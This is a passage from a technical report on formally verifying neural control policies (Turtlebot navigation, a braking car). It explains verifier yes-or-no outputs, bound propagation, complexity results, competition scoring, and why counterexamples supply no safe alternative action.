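# Yes-or-no answers from formal verifiers and the missing safe action when a neural policy fails

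## Neural policies, safety properties and verifiers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system can never do something its designers have ruled out. Engineers have long used it on ordinary software, and researchers now apply it to neural networks that choose actions, such as those that steer small robots or help aircraft avoid each other. The program that attempts the proof is called a verifier. Given a network and a safety rule, it tries to prove that the rule holds for every permitted input, or to find an input that breaks it.

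Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) noted in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a verifier typically reports only whether a safety requirement holds. If the requirement doesn't hold, the verifier offers no alternative to the behaviour it rejected, and they wrote that it is then "not clear what practitioners should do".

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, called the yes-or-no output too uninformative for several practical tasks, including correcting a network's actions while it runs and choosing between two networks that both fail. Two papers from November 2026 start from the same complaint. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, describe a gap between verifying whether a policy is safe and obtaining a safe one. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*,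 open by asking what to do when verification fails.

Calling the answers binary is a slight simplification, because many verifiers attach a counterexample to a negative answer. A counterexample is one concrete input, or one run of the system, that violates the safety property. It helps with debugging, but it records a wrong action without showing which action would have been right.

### Policies and the closed loop

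A policy is a function that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. The policies in this report are neural networks, which take a list of numbers as input and compute from it a few numbers that determine the action.

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) examines a neural policy for the Turtlebot 3, a fairly cheap robot common in research. The robot has to reach a target without a map. Its network takes nine numbers as input. Seven are lidar readings, which use a laser to measure the distance to the nearest object in directions 30 degrees apart across the front of the robot. The other two are the angle and distance to the target. The network has two hidden layers of 16 units each and outputs three scores, for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

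Engineers train such a network by reinforcement learning: the network acts in a simulator and collects a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more. Amir and colleagues set the reward at +1 for reaching the target and −1 for hitting something, with small amounts for getting closer. Collisions lower the average reward, so training discourages them, but it doesn't rule them out, which is why people want a proof that the network avoids them.

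The state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to determine what can happen next. The environment dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state; for a robot, that rule is physics. The policy may observe only part of the state. For example, a chair leg between two of the Turtlebot's laser beams is part of the state but doesn't show up in any of the policy's nine inputs.

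Policy and dynamics together make a closed loop. The policy reads the state and picks an action, the dynamics produce a new state, and the policy reads that one in turn. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the whole loop in one line:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, π is the policy and f is the dynamics. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, explain the idea with cruise control. A closed-loop cruise control adjusts the accelerator to hold the car's speed on hills and in gusts of wind. An open-loop one keeps the accelerator fixed regardless of hills or wind. Because a neural policy runs in a closed loop, each of its actions helps determine the inputs it receives next.

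### Safety properties

A safety property specifies outputs or states that must never occur for a given set of inputs or starting states. In its simplest form, it consists of a precondition, which describes the set of inputs, and an output that the network must not produce for any of them.

Take the Turtlebot with an obstacle straight ahead. In words, the rule is that it must not drive forward. Amir and colleagues encoded this as limits on the inputs. The forward lidar reading is so small that one more step would cause a collision, the other readings are large enough that the robot has room to turn, and the target is still some way off. The forbidden output is any in which "forward" gets the highest score. The verifier then looks for nine numbers that meet all the limits and yield the forbidden output. (Some researchers write down the wanted output instead, as Landers and Doryab do, so it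 pays to check which convention a paper follows before reading its results.)

The forbidden output can also depend on the input. Corsi and colleagues used a simulated arena called Particle World, where the agent has four distance sensors and picks a direction and a step length. The step length is the network's highest output multiplied by 0.055, so a highest output of 0.8 for "up" means an upward step of 0.044 units. If the upward sensor reads 0.03, that step would hit an obstacle, so the property forbids it.

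Good test results are weak evidence that a network obeys rules like these. Amir and colleagues kept 780 trained policies, each with a success rate of at least 96% during training, and checked three versions of the collision rule, with the obstacle straight ahead, slightly left or slightly right. For 752 of the 780, the verifier found an input on which the robot drives into an obstacle it could have turned away from. Corsi and colleagues saw no collisions in 100 random trials of their five best Particle World policies, but a verifier then found unsafe inputs for all five.

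In this literature, "safe" means safe with respect to the stated properties, so a proof of safety does not rule out failures those properties don't cover. Corsi and colleagues concede that their lidar robot could satisfy every rule they checked and still hit something between two beams.

The Turtlebot rule's precondition guarantees room to turn, and the robot can turn on the spot, so every counterexample comes with a safe alternative action. A vehicle moving at speed may not have one.

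### One decision or many

The collision rule concerns a single decision, so checking it is step-wise verification, in which the verifier examines one call of the network and ignores what happens afterwards. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls certifying the network in isolation "open-loop verification".

Closed-loop verification checks the policy and its environment together over many steps. The user supplies a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states, which are themselves failures, such as a collision. The property holds if no run from any starting state ever enters an unsafe state. Verifiers commonly establish this by reachability analysis, which computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could be in.

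Proofs often cover only a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and even these limited proofs can be hard to obtain. König and colleagues trained decision trees, rather than neural networks, to balance a pole on a moving cart. Their verifier could not prove any of the policies with near-maximal scores safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one of them safe for only 27.

Step-wise checking has better tools than the other branch. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, noted that most work on verifying neural networks covers single calls to the network, as in image classification. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, still rate the step-wise tools as the most mature.

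Part of the reason is that a step-wise check needs no model of the environment, whereas a closed-loop check needs the dynamics or at least reliable bounds on them. Amir and colleagues avoided this requirement for one multi-step question, whether the robot can get stuck turning in place forever. They made the robot turn 30 degrees at a time, which is the angle between neighbouring laser beams. After a right turn, six of the seven readings move over by one place and only one is new, so the verifier can link one step to the next without a map of the room. This method doesn't help much when the robot drives to a new position.

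Verifying a policy over many steps also takes much more computation. Landers and Doryab point out that verifying t consecutive calls of a network with n units amounts to verifying one network with t × n units, so the worst-case work grows from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ. Even on the Turtlebot's tiny network, single-step queries usually took seconds, two-step queries took minutes, and 12-step queries, which cover a full turn, took a few hours. Of all the queries Amir and colleagues ran, 9.6% hit the 12-hour limit, and all of those were 12-step queries.

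Checking whole runs takes more work than checking single steps, but it can find failures that step-wise checks miss. Marzari and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that a policy can look sound at each step and still fail over a long run, because small errors add up. A state can also be harmless in itself even though no available action keeps the following states harmless. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that is already travelling too fast for braking to prevent a collision further on. Such states make up the losing set, from which no sequence of actions avoids failure, and a check limited to the next moment doesn't detect them until just before the failure.

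### The car and the wall

The running example is a simplified version of that car. The car is d metres from a wall and moves straight towards it at v metres per second. Once a second the policy reads d and v and picks one of two actions for the next second, keeping the current speed or braking at 5 m/s². The car can't steer or reverse. A state is unsafe if the car has reached the wall and is still moving.

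The dynamics are short enough to write out. If the car keeps its speed, d shrinks by v over the second and v stays the same. If it brakes from 5 m/s or more, v drops by 5 and d shrinks by v − 2.5, since the average speed during that second is 2.5 m/s lower than at its start. From below 5 m/s, the car stops within the second. Braking all the way from speed v takes v/5 seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives the stopping distance:

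(v/5) × (v/2) = v²/10 metres

The braking distance is 10 metres at 10 m/s. At 20 m/s, braking takes four seconds and covers 17.5, 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5 metres in successive seconds, 40 metres in all, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance.

Suppose the policy is a neural network, although a problem with two inputs and two actions hardly needs one. The trained network does well in tests, but nobody knows for certain what it will do at every combination of d and v.

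### Proof before deployment, decisions after it

Verification happens before deployment. König and colleagues describe it as a one-time proof for a fixed policy, and little harm is done if the proof takes all night. After deployment, the policy has to act at every step, including on the inputs for which the verifier found a violation. For the car, doing nothing means keeping its speed, which is one of its two actions and the one that ends at the wall. A deployer whose policy has failed verification therefore needs to get a safe action from another source, use a different policy, or keep the car out of use.

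Researchers have worked on four kinds of design that try to avoid taking a policy out of use when it fails verification. A shield is a component outside the policy that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. Corsi and colleagues proposed first mapping the policy's unsafe regions, the sets of inputs on which it picks a forbidden action, and then correcting it only there. A backup controller is a separate, simpler controller, trusted to keep the system safe, that takes over when the policy cannot be trusted. Repair means changing the policy itself so that it passes the verification it failed. Both of the November 2026 papers take this approach.

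## What a verifier's answer says and why it is yes or no

### The question in symbols

A step-wise verifier works from a policy π, a set X of permitted inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. It has one question to settle:

Is there an x in X such that π(x) is in Y?

In the Turtlebot's collision rule, X is the precondition and Y is the set of outputs in which "forward" scores highest. Closed-loop verification checks the same kind of property over whole runs.

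Tools usually print the answer as SAT or UNSAT, short for the logic terms "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable". The verifier turns the network, the precondition and the forbidden output into a list of constraints, then looks for an x that satisfies all of them. SAT means that such an x exists, so the policy breaks the rule, while UNSAT means that there is none, so the policy obeys it.

Some researchers use the words the other way round. Mazouni and colleagues write SAT for a policy that always meets its specification and UNSAT for one with a counterexample. This is also coherent, because they ask whether the policy satisfies the specification rather than whether anything satisfies the description of a violation. But a reader who confuses the two conventions would approve exactly the policies that failed. The meaning of Y can also change within one paper. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues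 define Y as the unsafe outputs, but in their worked example Y contains the outputs the designer wants, those where left or right outscores forward.

The rules of the field's annual contest, VNN-COMP, define what each answer means. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain that each specification file describes a counterexample, so a property holds when its file is unsatisfiable. From here on, this report uses SAT to mean that the property is violated.

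### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks that people verify are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two such units:

a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(x − 0.5)
y = a − 2b

The rule is that y must never exceed 0.6. Trying x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives y = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. These values all satisfy the rule, but infinitely many other inputs remain untested.

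Bound propagation handles all the inputs at once by passing a range through the network instead of a single number. If x lies in [0, 1], then a lies in [0, 1]. Since x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], b lies in [0, 0.5] and −2b lies in [−1, 0]. Adding the ranges for a and −2b puts y in [−1, 1]. That doesn't prove the rule, since the range goes up to 1.

No input produces y = 1, because that would require both a = 1, which happens only at x = 1, and b = 0, which happens only when x is 0.5 or less. Plain interval arithmetic treats a and b as independent, although both depend on the same x. The range it computes is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every output the network can produce and some it can't.

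When a verifier over-approximates a network's outputs, the rule holds if the computed range contains no forbidden output. If the range contains only forbidden outputs, every permitted input breaks the rule. If it contains both allowed and forbidden outputs, as here, the correct answer is "unknown". "Not certified" therefore means only that the bounds did not prove the rule, and this network is safe even though plain intervals fail to certify it. Showing that a network is unsafe takes either a concrete bad input or a range that lies wholly inside the forbidden set.

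The usual remedy is to cut the problem into pieces and bound each piece separately, a method called branch-and-bound. Cut the input range at 0.5. On the left half, x − 0.5 is never positive, so b = 0 and y = x, which is at most 0.5. On the right half, plain intervals still allow y up to 1. But both units are active throughout that half, so the ReLUs can be dropped from the formula:

y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x

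This falls from 0.5 to 0 as x rises from 0.5 to 1. So y is at most 0.5 on both halves, which proves the rule.

A program that used only plain intervals could also prove y ≤ 0.6 by cutting the input range into smaller pieces. On a piece from p to q in the right half, the interval bound is (1 − p) + (q − p), which is the true maximum plus the width of the piece, so narrower pieces have tighter bounds. Repeated halving proves the rule with five pieces. The same program could never prove y ≤ 0.5, although that rule is also true, because the piece that starts at 0.5 always has a bound of 0.5 plus its own width. The program would reach its time limit and report a timeout on a network that obeys the rule.

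Splitting on the units avoids this problem. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so two units have at most four on-off patterns, and within each pattern the network is a linear formula. A verifier that works through the patterns with exact arithmetic must eventually finish, and researchers call such a verifier complete. But it can take a long time, because 32 ReLUs, the same as the number of hidden units in the Turtlebot network, allow up to 2³² patterns, or about 4.3 billion.

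Modern tools try to avoid most of that work by using better bounds. Instead of a range, they trap each ReLU between two straight lines. Write z for x − 0.5. The line z/2 never rises above ReLU(z), so b is at least (x − 0.5)/2. Substituting this into the output gives

y ≤ x − 2 × (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.5

A single pass with no cutting proves even the rule that repeated halving failed to prove. The slope of ½ matters because the bound goes back to 1 with a slope of 0 or 1, even though those lines are also valid under the ReLU. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, using the same kind of gradient method that trains networks.

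On larger networks the lines leave some slack at every unit whose status is uncertain, and the slack builds up from layer to layer, so α,β-CROWN combines its bounds with branch-and-bound. NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records why a combination of choices failed so that the solver avoids repeating it. NNV first simulates sample inputs, which can find a violation with little computation, then tries rough bounds, then tighter ones, and computes the exact output set last.

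If the rule is tightened to y ≤ 0.4, it fails at x = 0.5, which gives y = 0.5. A verifier that finds this input reports SAT, returns x = 0.5 and stops. Every x strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 breaks the rule, a fifth of all permitted inputs, but the verdict would have been the same if 0.5 had been the only bad input. Computing all the bad inputs is a separate task with its own algorithms.

### Why the search is hard

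A claimed violation is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample and looking at the output. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a computer can check quickly. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that quickly solves all instances of any of them. Marzari and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues with showing that verification is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

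We can build most of a proof from the toy network. Its output equals x or 1 − x, whichever is smaller, so it is zero only when x is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Requiring a zero output therefore forces the input to be 0, for "false", or 1, for "true". A 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies m clauses, each listing up to three alternatives. To encode it, we build a network with one input per variable and feed each input through its own copy of the toy network. We then add a unit for each clause. For "p or q or not r", the unit is ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)), which is zero for true-or-false inputs exactly when the clause holds. The network's output is the sum of the toy networks' outputs and the clause units.

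No term is negative, so the output reaches zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. A verifier that decides whether this network can output 0 therefore also decides whether the formula has a solution. The network needs only 2n + m ReLUs, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and so for every problem in NP.

This construction uses many inputs, but verification is also hard for small networks if they are deep enough. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four units in each layer. Deciding whether such a network ever outputs 0 is NP-complete. Deciding whether the size of its output stays below a given threshold is coNP-complete, where coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems whose "no" answers have short evidence. The threshold problem is essentially the question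 above about y ≤ 0.6, with more layers.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that for width-four ReLU networks the problem remains NP-hard even when the verifier only has to distinguish clear violations from clear passes, separated by a fixed margin. The difficulty therefore does not come only from cases where the output just touches the limit.

A purely linear network, which has no ReLUs, computes one linear formula, so checking it is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that if each weight may vary within a range, however small, verifying the same networks becomes complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that ask whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That class contains NP, so the problem is at least as hard as the ones above.

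Robot policies often have few inputs, so it would help if verification time grew steeply only with the number of inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They consider a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n hidden units, and ask whether it ever produces a positive output.

The brute-force method lists all the regions on which the network is linear and checks each one. Its running time is on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. With one hidden layer of 100 units, that means roughly 100² = 10,000 regions for two inputs and 100⁹ = 10¹⁸ for nine.

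An algorithm with running time F(d) × N^c would be much better, where N is the size of the description, F is any function and c is a fixed constant, because more inputs would raise the multiplier F(d) but not the power of N. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT. Froese and colleagues proved that the positivity question is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the number of inputs. Researchers believe that problems that are hard for any of the classes W[1], W[2] and so on are not FPT, and each extra layer moves the question up one class. Even with only one input, the question is NP-hard if the depth can grow.

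They went further and called brute-force enumeration "essentially optimal". That claim relied on an assumption which fell the following month.

### What is left after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, said that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least about 2^(cn) steps. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed it in 1999, and hundreds of papers built on it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it, and Anthropic published another the same month. Fortnow and Gasarch covered the news two days later on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, under the title "The Exponential Time Refutation".

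The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the exponent as n × log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor. If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a formula with 2⁶⁴ variables, far more than any computer could store, is still three-quarters of n. The algorithms refute ETH, but they don't make hard instances easy in practice.

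NP-hardness does not depend on ETH. It is proved by explicit constructions like the one with the toy network, and it implies that no fast general verifier exists unless P = NP. The W-hardness theorems also still hold. Their consequences depend on the assumption that FPT and W[1] are different classes, and Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses that assumption in place of ETH to derive bounds that used to need ETH. ETH implies the assumption, but nobody has shown the reverse, so the assumption can hold even if ETH is false. If it holds, no algorithm for the positivity question has a running time of the form F(d) × N^c.

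The argument that enumeration is optimal no longer works. Froese and colleagues based it on a lower bound of n to a power proportional to d, which they derived from ETH. W-hardness alone would not rule out an algorithm that takes n^√d steps, for example. In the case above with nine inputs and 100 hidden units, that would be about a million steps instead of 10¹⁸, though nobody has such an algorithm.

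Molter reports that Szeider has proposed assuming directly that a particular grid version of the clique problem is as hard as ETH had implied. (A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to each other.) Szeider showed that this would rule out finding a clique of size k among n points in time F(k) × n^(o(k)), where the exponent grows more slowly than k. Froese and colleagues also start from a clique problem and keep the number of inputs proportional to the clique size, so the hypothesis looks strong enough to restore their bound. But it is only weeks old and was proposed to save results of this kind, so it supports the bound less strongly than ETH once did.

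The Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 gives a lower bound on running time in terms of ReLUs that is only slightly weaker than the one from ETH. It allows slightly faster algorithms for satisfiability problems but rules out any that reduce the exponent to a fixed smaller power, such as n^0.99. Brunner and colleagues prove that the hypothesis carries over to any problem into which 3-SAT can be translated without much growth in size. The toy-network construction is such a translation, since it uses 2n + m ReLUs. Under the hypothesis, then, no verifier can handle every network with k ReLUs in 2^(k^0.99) steps, even with an additional polynomial factor.

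The faster 3-SAT algorithms don't automatically speed up verifiers. A saving carries over only if someone can translate verification back into 3-SAT without inflating the quantity in which the saving is measured. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives an example from another problem. Cluster Editing asks for a small number of changes to a network's links that would split it into separate cliques. Researchers had used ETH to rule out a subexponential algorithm for it. The refutation of ETH reopened the question, but a faster algorithm followed only after a new proof tied the problem's running time to that of 3-SAT. A bound for verification that rests on ETH alone could fall in the same way. In an AFP interview published as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi said that the research built around the hypothesis would not simply disappear.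 That seems right for neural network verification, except for the optimality claim.

### What the competition scores and what it can miss

These are worst-case results, and tools do much better on many networks people care about. VNN-COMP measures how well they do. In 2025 its organisers ran the tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, each a set of related networks and properties. Every instance had its own time limit, and the limits within one benchmark could total at most six hours.

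A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong verdict loses 150. A tool that guessed whenever it got stuck would need to be right more than 15 times out of 16 to gain anything. The organisers gave no bonus for speed. They scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100, then added them up.

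Eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation. α,β-CROWN, led from the University of Illinois, came first. NeuralSAT from George Mason University was second and PyRAT from the French research institute CEA was third, followed by CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. Kaulen and colleagues also tried another scoring method, which swapped only NNV and nnenum. According to Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026), the seventh edition was due to take place in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026.

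The penalty is heavy because a wrong "safe" verdict is the most dangerous mistake a verifier can make. A verifier that never makes it is called sound. The competition can't catch every such mistake, because in general nobody knows the right answer beforehand. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if its counterexample works. A false proof therefore loses 150 points if some competitor finds an input that exposes it, and otherwise earns 10 points. A spotless record in VNN-COMP is decent evidence that a tool is sound, especially on networks where the other tools are good at finding counterexamples, but it is not a guarantee.

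Rounding is one way a false proof can arise. Computers store most fractions and large numbers approximately, in a format called floating point, while the theory of verification assumes exact arithmetic. Consider the one-unit network

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

with x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic y = x. In ordinary 32-bit floating point, the gap between 16,777,216 and the next number the computer can store is 2, so adding anything up to 1 changes nothing, and y comes out as 0 for every input. A verifier that simply ran its bounds in 32-bit arithmetic could prove y ≤ 0.5. The same network on a 64-bit machine would break that rule for about half of its inputs. Trained networks seldom contain weights like these, but the smaller errors they do produce can still decide a close case.

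Kaulen and colleagues found that, for some tools and instances, the output listed with a counterexample was missing or didn't match what the standard software for running the networks computed from the same input. The organisers ignored the listed outputs and recomputed them all. Anyone can check a counterexample this way, but a proof of safety has no single input to rerun, so an error in it is much harder to notice.

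Developers handle the risk differently. The PyRAT team states that its bounds remain valid under floating-point rounding. The α,β-CROWN team lists both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic in its competition entry. NNV also has a sampling-based statistical method for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone relying on an UNSAT verdict should check which arithmetic and method produced it, and whether the deployed network uses the same arithmetic.

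### Where the two-valued answer comes from

A verifier's answer is yes or no partly because the statement it checks, "No permitted input leads to a forbidden output", is either true or false. But a designer might well want to know more than that. In the toy example, the calculation had already shown that y never exceeds 0.5 before the comparison with the limit of 0.6. The verdict "holds" leaves out the margin of 0.1.

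Efficiency explains more of why the answer is only yes or no. One counterexample is enough to refute the rule, and searching further takes time without changing the verdict. A verifier can still continue past the first counterexample, though. NNV can construct the complete set of violating inputs for a network, and Mazouni and colleagues describe a tool called ProVe that reports the share of the input space in which a policy breaks its rule.

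The yes-or-no question is NP-complete, which strengthens the case for stopping once it is answered. Computing a complete map of the violations or the exact maximum output is at least as hard, because either result would also answer the yes-or-no question. Approximating the maximum doesn't help much, because Froese and colleagues proved that doing so to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Tool builders therefore have a good reason to settle for the least demanding question, although they could ask others.

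The yes-or-no format predates the competition, which began in 2020. Three years earlier, the hardness paper by Katz and colleagues already treated verification as a yes-or-no problem. The competition probably helps to keep the format in place, because a team gets 10 points for one counterexample and nothing for a second one, a margin, or a map of the unsafe inputs.

The answer contains no safe action for a different reason, which is that the verifier searches over inputs, not actions. In "is there an x in X such that π(x) is in Y?", the only unknown is x. The policy is fixed, and the only actions considered are the ones it outputs. Even a list of every violating input would still be a list of inputs. Finding a safe action requires a different question: given this state x, is there an action a after which failure is still avoidable? The unknown is now a, and answering the question requires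 the dynamics instead of the policy. A step-wise verifier never receives the dynamics.

Suppose the rule forbids the car from keeping its speed at 20 m/s when it is less than 60 metres from the wall, and the verifier finds that the policy does so at 50 metres and at 30. Both counterexamples have the same form, an input paired with a forbidden action. But the car needs 40 metres to stop, so braking would prevent a crash at 50 metres but not at 30.

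## Why a failed verification leaves the deployer without a fallback

The complaint that a negative verdict leaves a deployer stranded rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Policies that do well in tests usually fail verification somewhere.
2. The verifier's answer contains no alternative action.
3. A deployed system has to do something at every step.
4. Discarding or retraining the policy does not guarantee a policy that passes.

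If all four hold, a deployer can end up with a faulty policy and no safe action for the inputs on which it fails. The verifier searches only over inputs, so its answer doesn't include an action, and a running system can't skip a step. How often policies fail and whether training another one helps are empirical questions.

### Policies that pass their tests and fail verification

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies on each of two tasks, Particle World and robot navigation without a map. The policies for each task had the same architecture and were trained with the same standard algorithm, PPO, differing only in the random numbers that set their initial weights. The five best in Particle World reached the target in 91% to 97% of runs, but they failed verification despite 100 trials without a collision. The researchers report that none of the hundreds of policies they analysed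 was safe on every input, although they list verdicts only for these five.

The paper's next table gives collision rates for the same five policies without a shield: 0.21%, 0.27%, 0.33%, 0.41% and 0.62%. These rates are consistent with the clean record in 100 trials. If the figures are percentages of runs, a policy that crashes in 0.33% of them would complete 100 runs without a crash about 72% of the time. All five policies would do so about 16% of the time, which is unlikely but plausible. In general, a clean record over 100 runs is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3%.

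So longer testing would probably have exposed these policies too, which makes the survey weaker evidence for verification over testing than it first appears. But all five policies crashed in the simulator, which shows that at least some of their violations occur in practice. Failing verification doesn't show this on its own, because the Particle World rule has to hold for every combination of sensor readings, agent position and target position, and a policy could fail only on combinations that never occur on the simulator's five maps.

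Longer testing doesn't always reveal violations, though. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) gave 25 policies a much longer test in Jumping World, a grid on which the agent must not step into a cell with an obstacle. Each policy took about 120,000 actions without a collision, yet the verification tool found violating inputs for every policy, covering 0.05% to 0.09% of the input space. If the agents had encountered all inputs equally often, each would have encountered roughly 60 to 110 violating inputs during the test. They encountered none, so these inputs must lie where the agents seldom go. When the researchers started runs close to the violating inputs, 1.1% to 2.1% of those runs ended in collisions.

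They then repeated the comparison on a simulated Turtlebot 4, a newer version of the robot, with 17 inputs. Its five policies collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary runs and in 17% to 23% of runs that started near a counterexample.

These results, along with the 752 out of 780 Turtlebot policies that failed Amir and colleagues' collision rules, support the fairly narrow claim that ordinary reward training on small navigation tasks rarely produces a policy that obeys a collision rule on every input. Corsi and Amir co-wrote all three papers, and every task involves steering around obstacles. In Particle World the reward was +5 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision, so the training wasn't designed to make the policy obey the rule on every input. Two toy tasks can't show how often policies fail when the training is designed to do that, or how often they fail on very different kinds of rules.

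Larger networks did worse in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs*, which suggests that small network size does not explain the violations. On the robot task, the average share of violating inputs rose from 1.69% for networks with two layers of 32 units to 4.59% for networks with six layers of 256. Even these larger networks are far smaller than the ones that drive cars or control humanoid robots, which current verifiers can seldom handle.

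### Training another policy

Replacing a policy removes its violations but usually introduces new ones. Corsi and colleagues took the counterexamples of one Turtlebot 4 policy and started four other policies near them. Those policies collided in only 1% to 3% of runs, about their usual rate. Bad inputs therefore seem to depend more on the individual network than on the task, so a deployer can't use one policy's failures to predict where the next one will fail.

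Training the same policy further has a similar problem. Snapshots of one Jumping World policy, taken 20 updates apart near the end of training, had unsafe regions in different places. Amir and colleagues looked for cases in which a policy obeyed a rule at one stage of training and broke it later. They tested three training algorithms, with 52 random seeds for each, on two rules against turning in circles forever. They found 21 such cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO, so the number of cases depended heavily on the algorithm.

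*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) reports that surgical-robot policies trained on only some of the safety rules never broke those rules but violated others much more often. The researchers suspected that the policies were compensating but said this needed further study.

*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) alternates training with verification until the verifier proves every rule, and reports good results on six control tasks. But such a loop guarantees a safe policy only if it ends, and nothing ensures in advance that it will.

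### What a counterexample adds

A counterexample is much more useful to the developer than a bare "no". For the Turtlebot collision rule, it is a full set of values for the network's nine inputs, and running the network on them shows by how much "forward" outscored the other actions. The developer can set up the same scene with a real robot, as Amir and colleagues did to confirm that the policies they had flagged behaved badly. The developer can also start tests near that scene or add the case to the training data.

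The safe alternative in this example, turning, comes from the rule's precondition, not from the counterexample. Without such a precondition, the deployer could not tell from the same nine numbers whether turning was safe.

A counterexample is also a single point. Suppose the verifier finds that the car's policy doesn't brake at exactly 50 metres and 20 m/s, and the developer adds an instruction to brake there. The car will almost never be in that exact state again, and at 50.01 metres the network decides as before. A useful correction has to cover a range of states, and one point doesn't determine where that range should end.

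*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) gives some idea of how much the information missing from a yes-or-no answer could help. The method trains a network to serve as a safety certificate, a function meant to separate safe states from unsafe ones, and corrects it until a verifier accepts it. On a pendulum task, this took an average of 1,563 rounds when the corrections used whole regions of violations and 1,934 when they used randomly sampled points. The second figure varied between runs by about 500 rounds either way, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

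Some counterexamples are spurious, meaning they describe something the real system never does. With a step-wise verifier, anyone can rerun the network and confirm the wrong output, but this doesn't establish that the input can occur. Closed-loop tools that over-approximate may report a violation involving only states that no run reaches. Marzari and colleagues describe this problem for recurrent policies, which carry a memory of earlier inputs from step to step. The verifier has to consider many possible memory contents and usually can't determine which of them a real history could produce. A developer who corrects a spurious counterexample gains nothing and may break something that worked.

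When the counterexample is a whole run, the mistake may come well before the crash. Say the car starts 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, keeps its speed for two seconds and then brakes until it hits the wall. Its last two actions were both to brake, so neither needs correcting. The mistake was not braking 40 metres from the wall, when the car could still have stopped just in time.

Software engineers know this problem well. *Probabilistic Failure Analysis in Model Validation & Verification* (2016) notes that error traces are usually long and that the origin of the error might be anywhere along them. *Towards Efficient Verification of Parallel Applications with Mc SimGrid* (2025) searches for the "critical transition", the last step after which the failure is inevitable. A tool described in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) marks the values in a trace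 that made the rule fail. The tool is fast because it doesn't use a model of the system, but without one it can't determine what would have happened after a different action.

### Choosing among many candidates

One failed policy may not be much of a problem, because training takes few resources and a developer can verify hundreds of policies and deploy one that passes. In the doctoral thesis *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi (2023) recommends this over checking during training, which would mean pausing the training repeatedly. Corsi argues that in a set of policies with clean test records, at least one will probably pass.

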